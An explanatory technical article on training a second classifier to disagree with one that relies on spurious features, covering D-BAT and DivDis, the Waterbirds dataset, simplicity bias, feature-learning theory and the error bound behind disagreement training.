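# Training a second classifier to disagree with one that relies on spurious features

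## Why train one classifier to disagree with another?

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph of a bird. Developers normally train it on labelled examples, adjusting it until its predictions match the labels. The trained classifier can be accurate on new data of the same kind but fail when the data change, because it relies on something that merely accompanied the label in the training examples.

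One family of methods starts with a classifier that relies on spurious features and trains a second one on the same labels, with an added penalty for giving the same answers as the first on other, usually unlabelled, data. The hope is that the second classifier will have to use different features, and that these will keep working when the spurious ones fail. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, D-BAT, at almost the same time as *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced another, DivDis.

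The ordinary way of training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures how badly a prediction misses its label, ERM looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The training objective weights every example equally and doesn't depend on how the model arrives at its predictions. A rule that is right on 95% of the examples receives most of the available reward, whether or not it is the one the developer intended.

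### Birds and backgrounds

The standard illustration is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds in the training set on water (ocean or lake) and 95% of the landbirds on land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The 4,795 training images fall into four groups, with the counts that *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022) gives:

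| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The kind of bird is the core feature because it determines the intended label and still predicts it when the data change. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label only in the training data. Spurious features also occur in real images, not just composite ones. Lee and colleagues cite a chest X-ray dataset in which many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to rely on the drain and then do worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

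A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right, but every image in the two small groups wrong. Because average accuracy hides this failure, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the classifier handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image network, by ERM until it fitted every training image. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds, but the average weights the groups by their share of the training set, which raises the average. After a single pass through the data, the same kind of network had an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, close to what a classifier using only the background would get.

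The two features differ in invariance. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses data collected in several environments (different places, times or conditions) to find relations that hold in all of them. A representation $\Phi$ of the input yields an invariant predictor if the same classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment. For the usual losses, this means that $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h]$, the expected label given the represented features, is the same in every environment.

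The test is easy to do by hand on Waterbirds. In the training set, 85% of the images with a water background show waterbirds (1,057 of 1,241). In the pooled validation and test images, the figure is 22% (908 of 4,095), the same as for land backgrounds, so the background there carries no information about the label. The kind of bird gives the label in both sets. An invariant classifier's predictions depend only on features like this, whose relation to the label stays the same.

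### When the labels fit both rules

The 240 training images in the small groups are exceptions to the spurious correlation. A classifier that relies only on the background gets them wrong, and a training method can exploit those errors. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, finds such images by checking which predictions flip when the input is slightly disturbed, then rebalances the training set in their favour. This raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups are known.

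Take the 240 images away and that route closes. The correlation is now complete. Every remaining waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, so "classify by bird" and "classify by background" both fit the labels perfectly. Lee and colleagues describe the situation through the set of near-optimal classifiers,

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \},$$

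where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of classifiers the network can represent and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$ on the distribution $p$ that the labelled training set, or source data, came from. For small $\varepsilon$, any two members of this set give nearly identical answers on source data. Holding some source images back for validation therefore does not help to choose between them, and neither does collecting a million more of the same kind. Data from several environments are no remedy either if the spurious feature behaves identically in all of them: *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that the invariant part of the problem can then be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

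When several features fit the labels equally well, ordinary training leaves the choice between them to the tendencies of the learning procedure. Neural networks often have a simplicity bias, meaning they tend to learn the simplest feature that fits. When that feature is the background, ERM learns the wrong rule, and no measurement on source data will reveal the error.

### Training the second model

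The methods considered here bring in extra information in the form of target data: examples from a different distribution, usually without labels, on which the spurious correlation is weaker. In the basic version the first model $h_1$ is an ERM classifier that stays fixed. The second model $h_2$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}(h_2) + \alpha\, A_{\text{target}}(h_1, h_2),$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss on the source labels, $A_{\text{target}}$ measures how far the two models agree on the target data, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. Methods differ mainly in what they count as agreement, and some, DivDis among them, train the classifiers side by side instead of one after the other.

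Suppose $h_1$ classifies by background, and the target data include a gull in a bamboo forest. $h_1$ predicts "landbird". No source label covers this combination, so the penalty can push $h_2$ towards "waterbird", which a classifier based on the bird would also predict. For a gull over the sea, both models predict "waterbird", and the penalty pushes $h_2$ away from that label. But the source data contain about a thousand similar images labelled "waterbird", so the ordinary loss counteracts the penalty. If training goes well, $h_2$ reaches the lowest total loss by classifying by bird.

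The procedure produces two classifiers but doesn't show which is the intended one. Choosing between them is called disambiguation, and it requires outside information, typically a few labels from the target data. Lee and colleagues rank the target images by how far the classifiers' predictions differ, obtain labels for the top few (16 in most of their experiments), and keep the classifier that gets more of them right. This method needs few labels, but it can only select from the classifiers that training has produced. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, then assume a perfect choice and report the better classifier each time. Such results measure whether training produced a good classifier, and a user who has to choose with only a few labels may do somewhat worse.

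### Three conditions for success

**The first model uses the spurious feature and little else.** In a simplified setting with two binary features, Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the feature the first model ignores, assuming that model follows the other feature exactly. In practice, a first model might go by the background but also recognise an obvious duck. It would then correctly predict "waterbird" for a duck in a forest, and the penalty would push the second model towards the wrong answer, "landbird". *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar explanation for D-BAT's poor results on datasets where training does not strongly favour one feature. The fully trained ResNet50 above has 60% accuracy on its worst group, so it does not classify by background alone. A first model that relies only on the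 core feature is less of a problem, because disambiguation can keep it.

**The method assumes that the core feature is the next way of fitting the labels that training finds.** A large network can fit the source labels correctly while giving almost any answers on other images. For eight unlabelled images and two classes, there are 256 possible sets of answers. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for $n$ target examples, there can be $2n-1$ classifiers (15 for eight images) of which no two agree on more than half the examples and none does better than chance. The method therefore relies on the same simplicity bias that caused the original problem, and works only if the bird is the next simplest feature after the background.

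The second model can disagree with the first without learning anything about birds. If the target photographs are visibly different from the source photographs (sharper, for instance), the second model can classify source images by their background and reverse that rule on sharp images. It then fits every label and contradicts the first model throughout the target data. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature, and Daniels and colleagues list much the same problem as a fundamental limitation of their own method, ACE.

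**There are examples on which the core and spurious features point to different labels.** Without gulls in forests or sparrows at sea, a bird classifier and a background classifier give the same answers everywhere, and a penalty on agreement cannot favour one over the other. The relevant quantity is the mix rate, the share of target examples on which the two features conflict:

$$r = \Pr_{x \sim \text{target}}\left[C_{\text{core}}(x) \neq C_{\text{spurious}}(x)\right]$$

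Here $C_{\text{core}}(x)$ and $C_{\text{spurious}}(x)$ are the labels that each feature alone would give. The mix rate $r$ is 50% in the pooled Waterbirds validation and test images and 5% in the original training set. Benoit and colleagues use the "spurious ratio", which with two features is $1-r$, and find that both D-BAT and DivDis fall to chance as $r$ approaches zero. The "mix ratio" in the DivDis paper is instead a property of the source data. A user with unlabelled data generally does not know $r$, which is a practical difficulty for every method that depends on it.

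### Disagreement is not invariance

A classifier can disagree with one that relies on the background and still use the background itself. Lee and colleagues give the example of any two-class classifier paired with a copy that outputs the opposite label on the target data. The two disagree on every target example but use identical features.

Training the second classifier to disagree with the first does not ensure that it uses an invariant feature, one whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. The penalty compares the two classifiers and uses no labels outside the source data. The second classifier could therefore satisfy the objective equally well by relying on another spurious feature instead of the background, such as a bluish tint in the waterbird photographs, if one were available.

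A bird classifier agrees with a background classifier on a fraction $1-r$ of the target data, because birds often appear against their expected backgrounds. Penalizing all agreement therefore pushes the second model to disagree more often than a correct bird classifier would. If the penalty is strong enough, the second model may start to treat water as evidence *against* a waterbird, in which case it still depends on the background.

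Invariance is not sufficient by itself either. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a predictor that uses no features is invariant but of little use. Methods that aim at invariance directly usually need labelled data from several environments. Disagreement is appealing largely because it avoids this requirement, but invariance must then be checked afterwards on labelled examples where the spurious feature varies. Worst-group accuracy provides this check only for spurious features that someone has labelled.

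### The datasets

Besides Waterbirds, the experiments draw mostly on six sources of data.

- Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits with added colour. In the original version by Arjovsky and colleagues the colour matches a two-class label on 80% and 90% of the images in the two training environments and on only 10% at test time, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues give each of the ten digits its own colour, a complete correlation.
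- The "dominoes" images join two pictures into one, a handwritten 0 or 1 with either a car or truck (from the CIFAR-10 collection) or a coat or dress (from Fashion-MNIST), and the digit is the simple, spurious half.
- CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to tell blond from dark hair and gender is the spurious feature; only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
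- MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, which the classifier must sort into entailment, contradiction or neither, and in which words such as "never" spuriously signal contradiction.
- Camelyon17 contains medical images for tumour detection from several hospitals, with test images from a hospital that contributed nothing to the labelled training set.
- Office-Home covers 65 kinds of everyday item in four styles, and the experiments here train on product photographs and clip art and test on real-world photographs.

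The suffix "CC", as in Waterbirds-CC, marks dataset versions that Lee and colleagues made completely correlated by keeping only the majority groups in the source data. Camelyon17 and Office-Home have no such version. Nobody built a particular spurious feature into them, so their mix rate is unknown, and it is harder to attribute an improvement on them to the second model finding the core feature.

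## Which features does ordinary training learn first?

A penalty for agreeing with the first model is most useful if that model relies on the spurious feature alone. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) provides the best-known evidence that ERM can produce such a model. Later work shows, however, that many ERM networks also learn the core feature, even when their predictions depend little on it.

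### One feature out of fifty

To measure simplicity bias, Shah and colleagues call a feature simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. For example, if the feature is a single number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, the boundary needs four pieces.

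Their main synthetic dataset has 50 such numbers per example, one of the one-piece kind and 49 with five bands. Any one of the 50 is enough to determine the label. To find out which of them a trained network used, the researchers scrambled some of the numbers across examples, which removed their information about the label, and left the rest alone. Scrambling the one-piece feature reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling all 49 others left both the predictions and the raw scores behind them unchanged. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. These kinds of network had enough capacity to learn the banded features, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once the one-piece feature was gone.

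The dominoes images with vehicles come from the same paper. Every car appears with a zero and every truck with a one, so either the digit or the vehicle is enough to predict the label. Four standard image networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from.

In a harder test, the simple feature predicted the label for only 95% of the examples, while the complex features, now with seven bands, predicted it for all of them. Fully connected networks still used the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 100%, so they had also fitted most of the exceptions, but not in a way that generalized to new ones.

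Ensembles of independently trained networks still ignored every complex feature. A different random starting point does not by itself lead a network to learn a different feature, which is the practical argument for explicitly penalizing agreement between the classifiers.

Shah and colleagues also prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, gradient descent puts nearly all the useful weight on a one-piece feature and almost none on a three-band one. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) extends the theory to data that no straight boundary can separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that the neurons that matter line up along a few directions early in training, and that widening the network adds no new directions. For one family of datasets, they also show that the simplicity bias strengthens late in training.

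All this favours disagreement methods, but Shah and colleagues built their data to have a large gap in complexity between features, and in most of their tests the correlation was complete.

### Spurious features without a simplicity advantage

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks with no gap in complexity between the core and spurious features. A straight boundary on the core feature predicts the label perfectly, while the spurious feature is wrong on some training examples. ERM still uses the spurious feature, even though doing so seems unnecessary. They trace this to two properties of the training data, which they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

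A numerical example illustrates statistical skew. Let $c$ describe the bird ($+1$ for a waterbird, $-1$ for a landbird) and $s$ the background ($+1$ for water, $-1$ for land). The label $y$ always equals $c$, and it equals $s$ on 95% of the training examples. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w_c c + w_s s$, and both weights start at zero. The first step of gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the average of its feature times the label. That average is 1 for the bird and $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$ for the background, so after one step $w_s$ is nine-tenths of $w_c$.

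Later steps should correct this, but the updates shrink as the loss falls. With the exponential loss $e^{-y(w_c c + w_s s)}$ and continuous training for a time $t$, the weights have an exact solution:

$$w_c + w_s = \ln(1 + 1.9t), \qquad w_c - w_s = \ln(1 + 0.1t).$$

| Training time $t$ | Bird weight $w_c$ | Background weight $w_s$ | Ratio $w_s/w_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
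| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |

The background weight never disappears. It only shrinks relative to the bird weight, at the rate $1/\ln t$, and Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this takes longer when the spurious correlation is stronger. The classifier in the table gets all four combinations of bird and background right, but it still depends on the background. At $t = 100$, a background 2.7 times as strong as those in training is enough to flip its prediction for a bird in an unusual place.

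Geometric skew remains even after unlimited training. On data like these, gradient descent eventually approaches the max-margin classifier, which is the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose that some birds are hard to make out, with $c$ only $\pm 0.2$. The thousands of photographs with the usual backgrounds include a few of these, but the handful with unusual backgrounds happen to show only clear birds. A classifier that goes by the bird alone needs $w_c = 5$ to bring the hard cases up to a score of 1. One that also uses the background can manage with $w_c = 1.67$ and $w_s = 0.67$:

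- a hard bird on its usual background scores $0.2 \times 1.67 + 0.67 = 1$;
- a clear bird on an unusual background scores $1.67 - 0.67 = 1$.

Using the background reduces the overall size of the weights (the root of their summed squares) from 5 to 1.8, so the max-margin classifier uses it. A hard bird on an unusual background, which the training data did not contain, then scores $0.33 - 0.67 = -0.33$ and gets the wrong label. Nagarajan and colleagues found the precondition for this in real images. The weights needed to separate handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 pictures grow with the number of examples, so fitting a small group takes smaller weights than fitting a large one.

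They also separated the two effects in neural networks. Starting from a balanced dataset, they copied the majority examples until these outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copying doesn't change the geometry, so any added reliance on the spurious feature must come from statistical skew. Reliance increased for both a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The proofs cover only linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, where reliance disappears when both skews do, but they show that a simple core feature does not protect a classifier from relying on a spurious one. In both worked examples, however, ERM uses the two features together, whereas a disagreement method ideally starts from a first model that relies only on the spurious feature.

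### Learning both at once

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a similar result for a case where neither feature predicts the label perfectly. Each example contains a core signal that points to the wrong label with probability $\alpha$, a spurious signal that does so with probability $\beta_e$, and noise. The error rate $\alpha$ is the same in every environment $e$, while $\beta_e$ varies. They train a small convolutional network by ERM on pooled data from two environments. If all the error rates are below one half and the spurious signal is more reliable on average, $\alpha > (\beta_1 + \beta_2)/2$, the network learns both features at the same time but learns the spurious one faster at every step.

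Their running example uses the rates of the original Colored MNIST, with $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta_1 = 0.1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.2$. The average product of signal and label is $1 - 2(0.25) = 0.5$ for the core feature and $1 - 2(0.15) = 0.7$ for the spurious feature. These averages set the initial growth rates, just as 1 and 0.90 did for the bird and the background.

The same argument applies to core features, so ordinary training learns the core signal first if it is more reliable than the spurious one. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Colored MNIST in which the digit's shape mispredicts the label 10% of the time and its colour does so 20% or 25% of the time. ERM reached about 73% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 12% to 17% when colour was the better predictor in training.

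The theorem treats both features as equally easy to learn, whereas Shah and colleagues varied complexity and mostly kept the correlation complete. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines the two factors in a single condition. If the spurious feature matches the label with probability $p$, the network initially learns it faster than the core feature when

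$$\beta^s (2p - 1) > \beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features. At $p = 0.95$ the spurious feature has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature, and at $p = 0.75$ twice as strong. The condition is hard to apply to a new dataset because the paper leaves "strength" as an unknown quantity.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied complexity and correlation directly in *Complexity Matters*. Their inputs are strings of $+1$s and $-1$s. In one set of tasks, the label is the product of ten particular entries and the spurious feature is the product of four others. Products of more entries are harder to learn by gradient descent. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how often the two products agree. The networks received fresh examples throughout training, so they could not succeed by memorising.

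Simpler spurious features generally delayed the learning of the core feature more, although even one nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. Raising $\lambda$ made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay grew sharply. The networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even with $\lambda$ at 99%.

A short calculation explains the delay. Suppose part of the network already predicts as well as the spurious feature allows, giving the label that this feature indicates a probability of $\lambda$. On the majority of examples, a share $\lambda$ of the total, the remaining error is $1-\lambda$. On the exceptions, a share $1-\lambda$, it is $\lambda$. The remaining push towards the core feature is proportional to the sum of share times error, $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. Without any spurious correlation it would be $1/2$, so the push has shrunk by a factor of

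$$4\lambda(1-\lambda),$$

which is 0.36 at $\lambda = 0.9$, 0.04 at $\lambda = 0.99$ and zero when the correlation is complete. Half of what remains comes from the exceptions, however few they are. This fits the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks mostly had no exceptions to learn from.

Qiu and colleagues also found that mostly separate groups of neurons handled the two features. At high $\lambda$, the spurious group kept its weight after the network had learned the core feature, but at about 60% it faded. In another set of tasks, whose functions build up from easier parts, the networks learned both features over the same period, so methods that identify exceptions by the network's early mistakes fail. The experiments place the core and spurious features in separate parts of the input, which limits how widely the results apply. Birds and backgrounds are roughly separate in this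 way, but features of a text often are not.

### Core features in the last layer

A network can contain a useful feature that has little effect on its predictions. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract, and it may give the useful feature too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) keep the earlier layers of an ERM network fixed and refit only the final weights, using a small labelled set in which the spurious correlation does not hold. If the new classifier does well on every group, the core feature must already have been in the network.

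They first checked how ERM networks trained on versions of Waterbirds would perform if a plain grey background replaced the land or water:

| Share of training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained on data with no exceptions recognised birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Its errors came from the weight it gave to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues observed that the class scores are close to the sum of the score for the bird alone and the score for the background alone.

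These networks had a head start because they were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many kinds of bird. The dominoes experiments used no pretraining. With a complete correlation, worst-group accuracy was 0%, consistent with the results of Shah and colleagues. Yet refitting the last layer recovered the core feature with high accuracy when the complex half of the image showed clothing or a second, harder pair of digits. It failed only for the vehicles, and it succeeded there too when exceptions made up just 1% of the training data. In these experiments, the core feature was therefore missing only when the correlation was complete and the gap in complexity was large. The scrambling test measures only a network's outputs, so it cannot detect a feature that is present but unused.

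Chen and colleagues got similar results on less artificial data. On the Camelyon17 tumour images, an ERM network had an average accuracy of 74.3%. Refitting its last layer with some labels from the test data raised this to 95.1%, so the network had already learned most of the features needed to classify images from the new hospital.

Refitting doesn't always succeed. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that the approach assumes the ERM network has learned both features. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and gets significantly better worst-group accuracy by using features from all layers. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to averaging an image's features over all positions,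 which mixes the object with its surroundings. Replacing the average with a learned weighting improved results on every dataset tested. A failed refit is therefore weak evidence that the network never learned the core feature.

### A simple pattern plus memorised exceptions

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) restates an account from the book *The Invariance Principle* (2026) in which the core feature plays a much smaller role. According to this account, training quickly finds a simple pattern that covers most of the examples, and reaches zero error by "merely memorizing the minority of examples that contradict this pattern". In the example given, most cows are photographed on grass and most camels on sand. The trained network classifies green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels, memorises the few exceptions, and misclassifies every new cow on a beach.

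The networks that Shah and colleagues trained with a 95% reliable simple feature behaved almost exactly like this. The account fits Waterbirds less well. The fully trained ResNet50 of Sagawa and colleagues got 60% of its worst test group right, whereas a background rule with memorised exceptions would score close to zero. Memorisation also can't explain how a network that has never seen an exception can recognise 94% of birds against a grey background. The account probably applies best when exceptions are few and the core feature is hard to learn.

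If it does apply, it helps disagreement methods. Memorised labels affect only the training images, so such a network classifies target data by background alone, however well it fits the source data.

### Which spurious features do pretrained language models use?

The image experiments mostly concern one spurious feature that the researchers chose. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for several at once in BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models that they fine-tuned by ERM on MultiNLI. They had another language model propose surface patterns, such as high word overlap between the two sentences, and used statistical tests to select ten that predict a label. To test whether the classifiers relied on a pattern, they had sentences rewritten to remove it while preserving the meaning, then measured how much the probability of the associated label fell.

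BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, which has stronger pretraining, relied on six. Neither model relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, although this pattern multiplies the odds of its label by ten. ERM therefore does not always use a strong correlation in the data. The rewriting often removed several patterns together, so the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit.

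Stronger pretraining helped on one task but not on another. On a test set where overlap in wording is misleading, accuracy was about 52% for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are spuriously associated with toxicity, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than BERT's (55.7% against 59.0%). Last-layer retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 71.8%, but on MultiNLI it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust.

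### Consequences for the second model

When the correlation is complete and the core feature is much more complex than the spurious one, the first model is close to ideal to disagree with, but the second model has to learn the core feature from scratch. The factor $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is zero, so once a network predicts from the spurious feature, fitting the source labels requires no further change. The penalty on target data has to provide the training signal that exceptions to the correlation would otherwise provide. In the milder cases that Kirichenko and colleagues examined, the network has already learned the core feature. A second model that starts from the same pretrained network may then need to do little more than reweight its features, so training is more likely to find the core feature next.

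The same abundance of features makes the first model less suitable, because it is more likely to use both the bird and the background. As with the duck in the forest, the penalty then pushes the second model the wrong way wherever the first is right about a bird in an unusual place. On the worst group of Waterbirds, a ResNet50 stopped after a single pass through the data would cause this far less often than the fully trained one, which makes it a more useful first model even though it is a poorer classifier. The choice of images also matters. If the score is a sum of a bird part and a background part, the penalty helps where the background outweighs the bird, and these will often be the photographs in which the bird is hardest to see.

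The BERT results also illustrate how a second classifier can disagree with the first without being invariant to spurious features. A classifier that stopped using negation but still relied on overlapping words would differ from BERT on many sentence pairs and be no closer to the intended task.

The first model may rely mainly on the core feature, as ERM did when shape was the better predictor in Colored MNIST. The penalty then pushes the second model towards colour or some other rule that fits the source labels. The disambiguation step can still select the first model, but a procedure that always kept the second would end up with the worse classifier.

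## D-BAT: a second network that contradicts the first on unlabelled data

Without target labels, nobody can measure how often an ERM classifier is wrong on the target data, but a second model can help estimate an upper limit on that error rate. Pagliardini and colleagues derived D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) from this limit.

### A limit on the first model's error

Suppose that some classifier $h^\ast$ labels both the source and the target data correctly. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(h, h')$ for the average loss of $h$ on the target data when $h'$ supplies the labels. With the simplest loss, which counts 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, this is the share of target examples on which the two classifiers disagree. Since $h^\ast$ fits the source labels, it belongs to the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{source}}$ of classifiers that fit them best, so

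$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(h_1, h^\ast) \;\le\; \max_{h_2 \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{source}}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(h_1, h_2).$$

The left-hand side is the first model's unknown target error. The right-hand side is that model's largest disagreement with any classifier that fits the source data, and calculating it requires no target labels. The inequality holds because the maximum is over a set of classifiers that includes $h^\ast$.

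In a version of Waterbirds with a complete correlation in the source data and a mix rate of 50%, a first model that classifies by background is wrong on half the target images. A bird classifier fits the source labels and disagrees with the first model on exactly that half, so the limit is at least 50%. It may be higher, because other classifiers that fit the source labels could also disagree with the first model about some of the gulls over the sea.

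D-BAT trains the second model to come close to the maximum disagreement. But the inequality bounds only the first model's error and doesn't guarantee that the second model is accurate. With two classes, the second model is right wherever it contradicts a wrong answer and wrong wherever it contradicts a right one. If the models disagree on 70% of the target data and the first is wrong on 50%, the second must be wrong on at least 20%. Maximal disagreement therefore produces an accurate second model only if the bound is close to the first model's true error.

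Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, used almost the same limit to predict how badly a classifier will do on new data. Across 11 image collections, they trained a linear "critic" to agree with the classifier on source data and disagree with it on target data. When the critic could use all the network's features, the limit held every time, but it exceeded the true error by an average of 19 to 28 percentage points, depending on how the classifier had been trained, partly because it includes an allowance for small samples. Such a margin is acceptable in a cautious forecast, but for D-BAT it suggests that maximal disagreement would often go well beyond the first model's mistakes.

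### Training one model after the other

Two changes turn the limit into a training objective. Minimising a measure of agreement takes the place of maximising disagreement, and the ordinary source loss takes the place of the strict requirement to fit the source labels as well as possible. This gives the objective stated earlier, source loss plus $\alpha$ times agreement on the target data. Training then has three steps:

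1. Train $h_1$ by ERM and keep it fixed.
2. Start $h_2$ from random weights.
3. Repeatedly draw a labelled source example and an unlabelled target example, and adjust $h_2$ to lower its loss on the first plus $\alpha$ times its agreement with $h_1$ on the second.

A third model would go through the same steps with a penalty for agreeing with either of the other two.

The derivation would also allow training both models at once, but Pagliardini and colleagues found this unstable. On a two-dimensional toy problem, simultaneous training produced two relatively simple classifiers, but they were more complex than those from sequential training. Neither was the simplest classifier, which ERM would have found. Pagliardini and colleagues prefer to keep that one because the simplest feature may be the core feature.

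The penalty applies only to the models' predictions. An earlier method by Teney and colleagues instead trains classifiers to have orthogonal gradients, so that they respond to different small changes in the input. Pagliardini and colleagues tried it on dominoes made from two pairs of digits. With two classifiers, it either lowered accuracy or barely reduced reliance on the simpler pair, whereas D-BAT learned both features. Their explanation is that two networks can have orthogonal gradients and still encode the same information. Teney and colleagues used up to 96 classifiers, so the comparison may understate what their method can do.

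### The agreement loss

For two classes, let $p_1(y)$ and $p_2(y)$ be the probabilities that the two models give to class $y$ for a target example. The agreement loss is

$$A = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big).$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of getting two different labels when drawing one at random from each model's prediction. The loss is small when this probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0.

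Suppose the first model gives class 1 a probability of 0.99:

| Second model's probability for class 1 | Probability of different labels | Agreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 3.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.5000 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.9802 | 0.02 |

Moving from confident agreement to indecision removes most of the loss, and moving on to confident disagreement removes nearly all the rest.

If the first model is undecided, with $p_1(0) = p_1(1) = 0.5$, the expression in brackets is $0.5\,(p_2(1) + p_2(0)) = 0.5$ whatever the second model predicts, so the loss stays at 0.69 and the example gives no training signal. If the first model gives one class a probability of 0.7, the signal is weak because the loss can only range from 0.36 to 1.20. The second model therefore learns mainly from target examples on which the first is confident. If the first model classifies by background, a photograph of a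 muddy shore contributes little.

The loss also becomes nearly flat when the second model agrees with the first and is even more confident. If the first model gives a class a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.9999, the gradient on the second model's score is about a fiftieth of what it is when the second model gives 0.5. This is a reason to start the second model from random weights, since an untrained network usually predicts probabilities near 0.5.

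When there are more than two classes, Pagliardini and colleagues reduce the problem to two by keeping the class that one of the models predicts and merging all the others. They report that this worked well with either model's prediction.

### A theorem for two binary features

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds a new feature in a simple case. Each input consists of two binary features, $a$ and $b$. In the source data both always equal the label, and the two labels are equally common. The first model predicts $a$ with certainty and ignores $b$. According to their Theorem 3.1, the second model then predicts $b$ and ignores $a$. The result is symmetric, so $a$ can be the background and $b$ the bird, or the other way round.

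The theorem defines the target distribution as uniform over all combinations of $a$, $b$ and label that do not occur in the source data. There are eight combinations and the source data contain two of them, so each of the remaining six has a probability of one sixth. Counted by input, the distributions are:

| Input $(a, b)$ | Share of source data | Share of target data | First model | Second model, according to the theorem |
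|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The features agree on a third of the target data, where the source labels require the second model to give the same answer as the first but the penalty requires the opposite. Taken literally, the theorem's solution has an infinite loss, because the penalty is $-\log 0$ when two fully certain models agree. The proof in Appendix C avoids this problem by averaging the penalty over only (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a weight of one half each. It therefore covers only target data on which the features always disagree, which is a mix rate of 100%.

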